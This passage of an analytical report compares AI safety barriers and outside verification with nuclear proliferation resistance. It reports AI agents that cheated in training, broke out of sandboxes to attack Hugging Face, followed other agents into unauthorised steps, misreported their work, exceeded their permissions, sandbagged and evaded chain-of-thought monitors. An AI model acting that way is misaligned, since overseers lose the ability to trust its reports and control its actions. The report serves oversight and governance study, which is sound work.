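| Training rewarded cheating | Disposition | Agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as one training run went on. |
| Agents rarely gave up | Disposition, aggravated by the test | No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. |
| Agents obeyed one another | Disposition | One agent paused over an unauthorised step, then continued when another told it to go ahead. |
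| The sandboxes leaked | Containment | Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the software service. |
| Monitors were off | Containment | OpenAI's present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. |
| Staff missed early signs | Containment | One team saw an agent using a message board in late May. |

OpenAI's account of the training is the most important evidence about disposition. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which encouraged similar behavior. OpenAI found that such cheating rose over the training runs that led to the incident. The company had not intended to teach this, but some of its tasks were broken or impossible, and its graders did not always detect stolen answers.

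Better containment would probably have stopped this attack, and the monitors should have been on. But weak containment does not explain why so many agents tried to get out. A well-aligned agent would have stopped and reported that its task seemed impossible.

The incident also complicates the argument that a model's disposition goes wherever the model goes. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, while others running on the same model joined in. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and supporting software of a commercial product. Because behaviour depends partly on the setting, even when the weights are unchanged, a company has to test a model in every setting where it plans to use it, including its own laboratory.

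Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the records, and they warn that it made errors.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use but had its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test, so the incident can't be blamed entirely on the research model. OpenAI called the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That description is hard to accept because Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other break-ins by the company's agents, including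 one at Australia's public health insurance system.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

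These results concern how the model behaved on its tasks, so leaky sandboxes cannot explain them. OpenAI had earlier reported that its Astra-class models were less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. If both assessments are right, alignment improved and then got worse within a single family of models. A company cannot assume that a new version behaves as well as the old one.

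The model had also become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", its term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain says it is hard to train an agent to push past obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the same persistence and disregard for limits.

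OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and use more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. It is also extending its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This addresses the cause OpenAI identified, but it will work only if the graders can detect new kinds of cheating, which earlier graders often could not do.

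OpenAI combines trained refusals with separate programs that look for dangerous requests and with later checks for abuse. It held the model back even though it had these layers, so it evidently did not expect outside safeguards to make up for a poorer disposition.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A missing capability should be less vulnerable to such changes, since further training can reward a model only for things it manages to do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long a capability would stay missing. The researchers were mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of the models, they removed biology texts that might be relevant to weapons from the training material.

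In the strictest version, a program discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a second program to keep some harmless documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the excluded subject, and in one format they did no better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

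The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on scientific text about the subject. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

Companies often adapt a model to their own work by training it on their own documents, which could accidentally disable a safeguard added after pretraining. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on unrelated encyclopedia text, such a safeguard quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out.

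Filtered models did well when given a passage that contained the answer, so filtering gave much less protection in those cases. An agent with a search engine might find such a passage, although a person could often find it too. Adding the other safeguard helped with this problem, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both retrained and given the missing information.

O'Brien and colleagues tested small models not intended to rival the best of their size, and they measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a dangerous project. A much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. The results are good evidence that leaving knowledge out of a model is a longer-lasting safeguard than training the model to withhold it, but they do not show that the knowledge would stay out of a leading system.

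### Whoever holds the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, study, adapt and retrain them. The developer cannot recall the copies. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that these *open-weight* models were only six to twelve months behind closed models, which companies keep on their own computers.

Alignment is especially easy to remove from an open model because the model usually keeps the underlying abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training after pretraining often adds only a thin "wrapper" around what the model can do. Further training can remove this wrapper without teaching the model much. If the model lacks a capability, the holder must also supply the missing knowledge, which takes more data and effort. Denaturing was meant to make uranium and plutonium harder to use in weapons in a similar way.

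The developer of an open model cannot guarantee how other people's copies will behave, because a built-in safety property protects others only as long as the holder leaves it alone or lacks the means to undo it. Such a property is still useful because most people who download a model do not want to make it dangerous, and some who do will lack the skill.

A company that keeps a model's weights private can refuse to let customers change them and can add its own filters and monitors. It must also protect the weights from theft, and its customers have to trust what it does with them. OpenAI held the models that attacked Hugging Face, and its own training had made their cheating worse.

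## Checking AI systems and AI agreements from outside

A company that keeps its models private asks customers, competitors and foreign governments to trust its account of them, because it has no proof to offer. Automated training sets the billions of weights in a model, and nobody can read them well enough to say with certainty why the model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give this as one reason for a treaty to halt the most ambitious AI development, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is an American group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival.

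Leading developers also accept that they have no proof their models are safe. In 2024 Anthropic sketched how a company might argue that a dangerous model was under control, but thought a mathematical guarantee of the model's real-world safety was probably infeasible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company isolates models during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

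Rivals have little reason to believe one another either. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say that laboratories make costly safety decisions without knowing whether their competitors keep comparable standards. Scher and colleagues expect that the governments of the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding AI chips.

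In *external verification*, people outside an AI system, and often outside the company or country that made it, check what the system does or how it was made. They can check a model's behaviour, a developer's conduct, or a state's compliance with an agreement.

| Object of the check | Main methods | What a good result can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's behaviour | Tests by outside evaluators | The model behaved well in the situations they tried | How it behaves elsewhere, or when it does not suspect a test |
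| A developer's conduct | Audits and embedded evaluators | The company did what it said it would do | Whether its procedures are good enough |
| A state's compliance | Chip tracking, inspection, informants and intelligence | The state probably kept to the agreed limits | Whether the models it was allowed to train are safe |

### Testing what a model does

In a *behavioural evaluation*, testers give a model tasks and record what it does. A tester looking for deception might ask an agent to finish a programming job and leave it an easy way to fake the result. Testers repeat the exercise with many variations because a small change in the instructions can change what the model does.

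If an agent cheats on a test, the tester knows that it sometimes cheats, but a clean result is weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a model passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That still allows as many as 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks, and the limit holds only if the tests resemble the model's later work.

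Existing evaluations may not catch the ways a new AI system fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that some of the company's staff had begun to use. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring access for a limited number of people. The new tests should catch the same failures next time, but nobody could have written them before seeing those failures.

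A model may also detect that it is being tested. This *evaluation awareness* can make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers usually find such awareness by reading what the model writes while it works, so they would miss it if the model did not mention the test.

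This bias probably makes models look safer than they are, since a model that suspects a test is less likely to take covert actions. It could also distort tests of ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports experiments in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors. Astra was able to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on an evaluation, without detection. Because OpenAI set out to provoke this, the result is evidence that Astra can sandbag, but not that it chooses to. Still, an evaluator who relies on a low score to declare a model harmless needs to know that the model was trying.

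One remedy is to base tests on real work, which should make them harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside evaluators can use real tasks only if the developer shares its records.

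### Auditing the developer

An auditor examines a company's records and procedures, often over a short period, while an *embedded evaluator* has lasting access to the company's unreleased models, training records and staff.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues for the second arrangement. Apollo is concerned with *subversion*, a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Before a company continues to develop leading models, Apollo wants it to be able to claim with confidence that:

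- training did not give the model an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations, including attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no propensity for it;
- the model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally;
- the company would detect subversive reasoning.

Ordinary outside testing addresses only the second claim. To check the first, an evaluator would need to see the training tasks and what the company rewarded. Checking the third requires logs of internal use, and checking the fourth requires access to the model's written reasoning. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not have checked the first claim, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover training.

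Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for embedded outside evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company could withdraw without breaking the law.

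Some legal duties already apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company manages the catastrophic risks covered by California's law on frontier AI and the "systemic" risks covered by the European Union's AI Act. It includes some risks from models used only inside the company, such as the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Auditors can compare the company's conduct with a published framework like this.

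In September 2026 OpenAI also published guidelines for its own training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, comprehensive arguments about risk supported by evidence. OpenAI admits it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

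A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The company keeps unalterable records of what its agents did and gives auditors enough access to check the safety case.

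An auditor could verify most of this by checking whether the dissenting report exists and whether training stopped after an unanswered alert. But a company can follow every step and still train a misaligned model, because everyone involved may have missed the same fault. The people with a veto also work for a business that falls behind its competitors when it pauses. Unlike an auditor, an embedded evaluator can run new tests when something looks wrong, but only while the company grants access.

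Common standards would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor. The commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. It would be more independent than any one company's review board, but the companies under scrutiny would have founded it.

### Checking that a state keeps an agreement

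Governments may also want limits on each other's AI development. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They admit the political will for it does not exist.

Their agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would have banned that training run.

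Training on this scale requires thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through mandatory reports, sales records, electricity use, informants, intelligence and surprise inspections. They would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those facilities.

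A hidden group of 16 chips, the most the limit allows, would be of little use for a banned training run but could easily complete one that should have had approval. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²².

The limits would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to ask for approval. Some advances come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

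The MIRI proposal therefore also restricts some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise argues that if governments control only computation, progress will continue through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues think that a few thousand to tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could interview them, protect informants and gather intelligence. Inspectors at permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

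This is much harder than counting chips, because a few people can develop an idea without a large building or noticeable electricity use. It also requires governments to watch scientists, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian state could abuse that power. They consider this danger smaller than the danger of an unrestrained race to superintelligence, but a government less convinced of their forecast could reasonably disagree.

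Even a perfect count of computation would show only how much training took place. If two developers each used 5 × 10²³ operations, one with graders that catch cheating and the other with graders that reward it, their models might have very different dispositions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that it uses limits on computation as a stand-in because the field does not yet understand safety well enough to verify it directly. The limits make sense as a crude way to hold back capability, on the theory that a less capable model can do less harm if it is poorly aligned.

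### Chips built to report their use

Inspectors could visit data centres less often if the chips there recorded the computation they performed. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that would report its computation to whoever is responsible for it and to an international agency. The agency could lower the limit on total computation as algorithms improved.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper published by the research institute RAND without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how such a system might work. They interviewed 18 experts. They say inspectors have to check both that the declared uses of large groups of chips follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. They describe six kinds of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

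| Source of evidence | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis. | The technical problems are unsolved, and owners may have to replace insecure chips. |
| Taps on the network | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware. |
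| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all the computing at a site. | The method probably needs separate computers that both sides trust. |
| Programmes for informants | Staff report violations confidentially. | Success depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them. | Some people lie well. |
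| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications. | Other countries find the results hard to check. |

Power meters can help inspectors check whether a data centre has done more computing than its owner declared. The owner declares a training run and hands over records of it under conditions that protect the owner's secrets. Inspectors repeat parts of the run on computers they trust to check whether the records are genuine. They then estimate how much computing the declared work required and compare this with an estimate based on the electricity the chips used. If the second estimate is much higher, the owner has to explain the difference.

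Taps and sensors have the advantage that owners could add some versions to chips they already have. Features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a government would have to trust the company that designed and made them, possibly in a rival country. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could also decline to install the necessary software, and nobody could force the owner to install it without knowing where the chips were.

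Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would have to depend mainly on informants and interviews, which are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

Besides counting operations, the same equipment could let a government confirm that a rival had run an agreed safety test on the model it declared. The treaty would then have the weaknesses of behavioural tests, since even a genuine score is misleading if the model recognised the test. Baker and colleagues accept that someone has to show separately that a technical rule achieves its purpose.

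### Reasoning that an overseer can read

Developers can also design models to be easier to check. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An agent about to fake a result may write there that it intends to, and a monitoring program or a person can then stop it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of monitoring as a new opportunity for oversight that is imperfect and may be fragile. They ask developers to consider how their decisions affect how well the chain of thought can be monitored.

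*Monitorability* is how well an overseer can follow an AI system's reasoning and actions. A model can become less monitorable by doing more of its reasoning without writing it down, or by gaining control over what it writes.

The developer's choice of what to reward affects the second risk. If a grader reads the chain of thought and marks the model down whenever it mentions cheating, the model can earn a better mark either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, and the grader may not be able to tell which. In its September guidelines, OpenAI therefore asks that graders not see the reasoning during training. But the company disclosed that graders had accidentally had access to the chain of thought in some training of recent models, and concluded that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. An outsider could confirm such a claim only with access to the training records.

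Until recently, models had little control over their reasoning. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks. Each task required a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Success rates ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent, depending on the model. The trade publication Forkast reports rates of 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

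OpenAI also tested whether Astra's reasoning would reveal misbehavior. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the company ran some tests without interfering and others in which it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was less likely to write down anything incriminating, and it sometimes went undetected by OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

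OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that it may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The company also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. But if the monitors that flagged misbehaviour in the 54,000 simulated tasks relied partly on the chain of thought, Astra could have been flagged less often in part because it revealed less. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment besides reading the chain of thought.

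Astra's design raised a further concern because it uses a *looped transformer*, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI developments, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

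Models are likely to keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one. Better pretraining and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but together they indicate that the trend will continue.

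Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss in monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when reading its reasoning makes its answer easier to predict. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model does not learn to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It is not yet known whether this works on a system as capable as Astra. Even reasoning that predicts the answer well could leave out a motive.

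In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the whole industry agree on capability thresholds and that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. For the first threshold, the company wants to know whether developers can reliably monitor the model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of four, and a lower figure is better. Perplexity is a sensible measure to track because OpenAI's researchers found that models with lower perplexity also reason better without writing anything down.

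Perplexity would be a difficult basis for an agreement, though. Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published results for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

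## Where the nuclear comparison fits AI and where it fails

Limits on AI would need an enforcer, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pointed to the IAEA as a model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) criticises this comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorts them into early attempts to control a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The choice between built-in barriers and outside checks is not one of its categories, so much of the comparison that follows is an interpretation of the evidence on each side.

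Published work directly supports one part of the nuclear comparison. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training an AI model to enriching uranium, chips to centrifuges, and data centres to enrichment plants. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools.

Other parts of the comparison have weaker support. Hatz reports that a scholar named Hickey, drawing on a Cold War missile treaty, argued for making permitted and restricted AI systems technically easy to tell apart, so that inspectors could one day check them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mostly stress how AI differs from nuclear weapons. But they also warn that people can cheaply strip a model of its safeguards, which is close to Acton's complaint about reactors.

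| Nuclear side | AI side | Basis for the comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denatured uranium or plutonium | A model that lacks a dangerous capability | Interpretation | Many dangerous capabilities are also the useful ones. |
| A protective feature that the owner can reverse | A model that its holder can retrain | Interpretation; Klyman and Piliero describe the AI half | The holder can copy the altered model without limit. |
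| Safeguards by design | Design for checkability, such as reasoning that an overseer can read | Interpretation, with some support from Hickey | A model may learn to control what it writes. |
| Material accountancy | Compute accounting | *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and colleagues, Krawec | Past computation leaves nothing to weigh. |

### Counting uranium and counting computation

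Nuclear material accounting works because matter does not vanish, and inspectors who doubt a figure can often measure the material again. Baker and colleagues take a similar approach to AI, which they call *AI compute accounting*. Permitted activities must account for all large-scale use of AI chips. Inspectors could in theory track electricity or algorithms instead, but electricity has many other uses, and algorithms take up so little space that finding them would require much more intrusive inspections.

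A 1 per cent gap in accounting can matter at a data centre, as it can at a large reprocessing plant. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the owner can show what the chips were doing for 99 per cent of that time. In the missing 7,200 chip-hours, the chips could have performed about 1.3 × 10²² operations at half speed. A training run of that size would need approval under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

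*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that comparing chips to nuclear material is inexact, because chips carry out the process rather than go through it. Counting chips is therefore like counting centrifuges, and inspectors still need records to learn what the chips have done. If the records have a gap, inspectors have no material they can weigh afterward to fill it.

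*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds similarities between chips and nuclear material, since both are expensive, countable and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are not radioactive, so passive detectors at a border will not find them.

Krawec matches a nuclear plant's inventory with a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems. She rates the list's feasibility as low because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. She considers a public database of company announcements, patents and chip shipments much more feasible, because researchers could build one without asking a government or a developer.

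### The model as a possible adversary

Proliferation resistance is defined against a single adversary, the host state, and the material it wants cannot act on its own. With AI, the adversary may be a government that breaks a treaty, a developer that hides what it has trained, or a user who wants help with an attack. The model itself may also act against its developer's wishes.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper distinguishes *misuse*, where the user is the adversary, from *misalignment*, where the AI is, because the two need different defences. They can occur together, for example if a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help it smuggle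 out its own weights.

Nuclear specialists distinguish thieves from host states because a barrier that hinders one may not hinder the other. The same is true of AI. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests hinders an ordinary user but does little against a government that holds the weights. Leaving knowledge of biological weapons out of a model hinders both the user and a misaligned model.

Alignment has no exact nuclear counterpart. A reactor designer assumes that the state is hostile and tries to obstruct it, whereas a developer that succeeds in aligning a model no longer has the model as an adversary. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat *capability control* as a separate goal from alignment, meaning hard limits on what a model may do that should hold even when somebody tries to get around them. Capability control is much closer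 to proliferation resistance than alignment is.

Diplomacy is probably the closest nuclear equivalent to alignment. When the United States reassures a worried ally, it hopes the ally will stop wanting a bomb. But a government can only influence what another government wants, while a developer can train a model's dispositions, test the result and try again.

The developer also has a motive to keep its model aligned, since it wants the model to follow instructions, but a state set on getting a nuclear weapon has a motive to remove the barriers in its way. Klyman and Piliero describe *permissive action links*, cryptographic locks that restrict access to nuclear weapons and that their owners also have a motive to keep. They write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote a former White House official who wants an AI equivalent that each country would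 be glad to see its rivals use. Sharing may be hard, though. Hatz cites a study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that countries need a high degree of trust to share complex safety technology because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

Even perfect alignment would protect against only one possible adversary, the model itself. A model that does what its developer intends would still serve a developer or government with bad intentions.

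### An isotope stays the same under test

Inspectors can measure the isotopes in a sample of uranium, and measuring it does not change it. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the lack of a comparable measurement for AI is the main obstacle to an IAEA for AI. An inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the engineers who built them, but Rost argues that verifying what an AI system can do requires an evaluator as capable as the system. Tests can also show that a model has a capability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one.

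More disclosure would not necessarily help. Rost contrasts today's leading AI models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if given access. Rost argues that even full access to a leading AI model's weights and training logs is not enough to assess it reliably, because the model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

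Nuclear safeguards depend on inference as well as measurement. The IAEA can measure declared material, but it cannot prove that a country has no hidden plant. It also has to infer a government's intentions from behaviour, and the government knows when inspectors are present. A state that borrows material from another plant for the day of an inspection is acting similarly to a model that behaves well because it has detected a test.

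Nuclear inspectors have material to measure, which limits how far a state can mislead them, but AI evaluators have no comparable way to measure a model's disposition. *Interpretability* research, which studies the computations inside a model, might one day provide one by exposing a misaligned model that has learned to pass its tests. In 2025 Shah and colleagues judged the field too young for that.

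Using AI to oversee AI partly answers Rost's point about the evaluator's ability. Two copies of a model could look for flaws in each other's work and explain them to a human judge, who would have to follow the explanation but would not have to find the flaw unaided. However, Shah and colleagues warn that an AI monitor may itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees. A radiation detector does not pose this risk because it has no aims of its own, though a state can tamper with it.

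### Barriers that wear out at different speeds

The uranium-238 in reactor fuel will still be there in a thousand years, but it protects less as more countries learn to enrich uranium. Leaving dangerous capabilities out of an AI model also protects less over time, and this protection probably weakens much faster. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, starts from the observation that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it. Chips improve, algorithms need less computation and knowledge spreads, so more people have a reason to acquire the capability. Even if a developer permanently leaves a dangerous capability out of its model, many others may be able to afford to build a model that has it a few years later.

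*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Countries that learned how to design a bomb often could not make one because they lacked the fissile material. Somebody who downloads a model has the finished product and needs only enough computing power to run it.

A company that keeps its weights private can repair built-in protection more easily than a reactor vendor can. A nuclear plant may run for decades with the barriers its designers gave it, and rebuilding it is expensive. OpenAI, by contrast, could suspend access to its model for long tasks and add monitoring before restoring access. Built-in protection is also easier to remove from AI than from a reactor, and whoever holds the weights can repair or remove it.

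### Which of the six measures carry over?

The Generation IV method uses six measures to describe how hard a pathway would be for a state that has already decided to follow it. The Generation IV International Forum wrote these measures for nuclear systems, so the judgements in this table are an interpretation.

| Measure | A person misusing a model | A misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Carries over as the skill needed to get past a refusal or restore missing knowledge | Carries over, but each new model may be more skilled |
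| Cost | Carries over for retraining, but copying costs almost nothing | Loses most of its meaning, because the model runs on computers that somebody else pays for |
| Time | Carries over, though analysts would need a shorter scale | Carries over on a scale of minutes to days |
| Fissile material type | Loses its meaning | Loses its meaning |
| Detection probability | Carries over if a company hosts the model, but not for private copies | Carries over while the model stays where monitors can see it |
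| Detection resource efficiency | Carries over as the monitoring needed for a given amount of use | Carries over in the same way |

Material type has no good equivalent in AI. Weapon designers can rank nuclear materials by how well they serve one purpose, but a model's ability to find flaws in software has no fixed place on such a scale because it helps both defenders and attackers. AI also has no equivalent of a significant quantity of nuclear material. The AI Frontiers article points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude weapon changes the country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

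The forum rates any time under three months as very low, so its time scale would have to change for AI. OpenAI's present monitoring would have given about a day more warning before the Hugging Face break-in. That difference would not show on the forum's scale, but it could have been enough to stop the attack.

Detection probability may be easier to estimate for AI than for nuclear plants. In a *control evaluation*, a team retrains or instructs a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage and sees how far it gets past the defences. Developers can repeat this thousands of times, which nuclear specialists cannot do with diversions of nuclear material. The estimate is only as reliable as the imitation, because a model that really was misaligned might try something the team had not thought of.

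Developers can save on monitoring by having a cheap program check every action and pass the suspicious ones to a more capable monitor. In a hypothetical example, the cheap program reads a million actions a day and passes on 1 per cent, or 10,000. The capable monitor sends 1 per cent of those, or 100, to human reviewers. If the cheap program catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and the capable monitor recognises 95 per cent of the harmful ones it receives, the reviewers see 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, of all harmful actions. Improving the capable monitor could never raise the total above 90 per cent, because the cheap program misses the other 10 per cent.

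None of the six measures would credit a developer for aligning its model, because they apply only once the adversary has decided to act. An AI developer cannot leave it to others to assess that decision, because how it trains a model helps determine whether the model becomes an adversary.

### Is either kind of barrier enough for AI?

INPRO's principle is that neither built-in features nor outside measures are sufficient alone, and this idea has a long history. According to the Generation IV International Forum, the INFCE and NASAP studies had concluded by 1980 that no technical arrangement would be immune to a state determined to get a weapon. Shah and colleagues reach a similar view about AI, but for different reasons.

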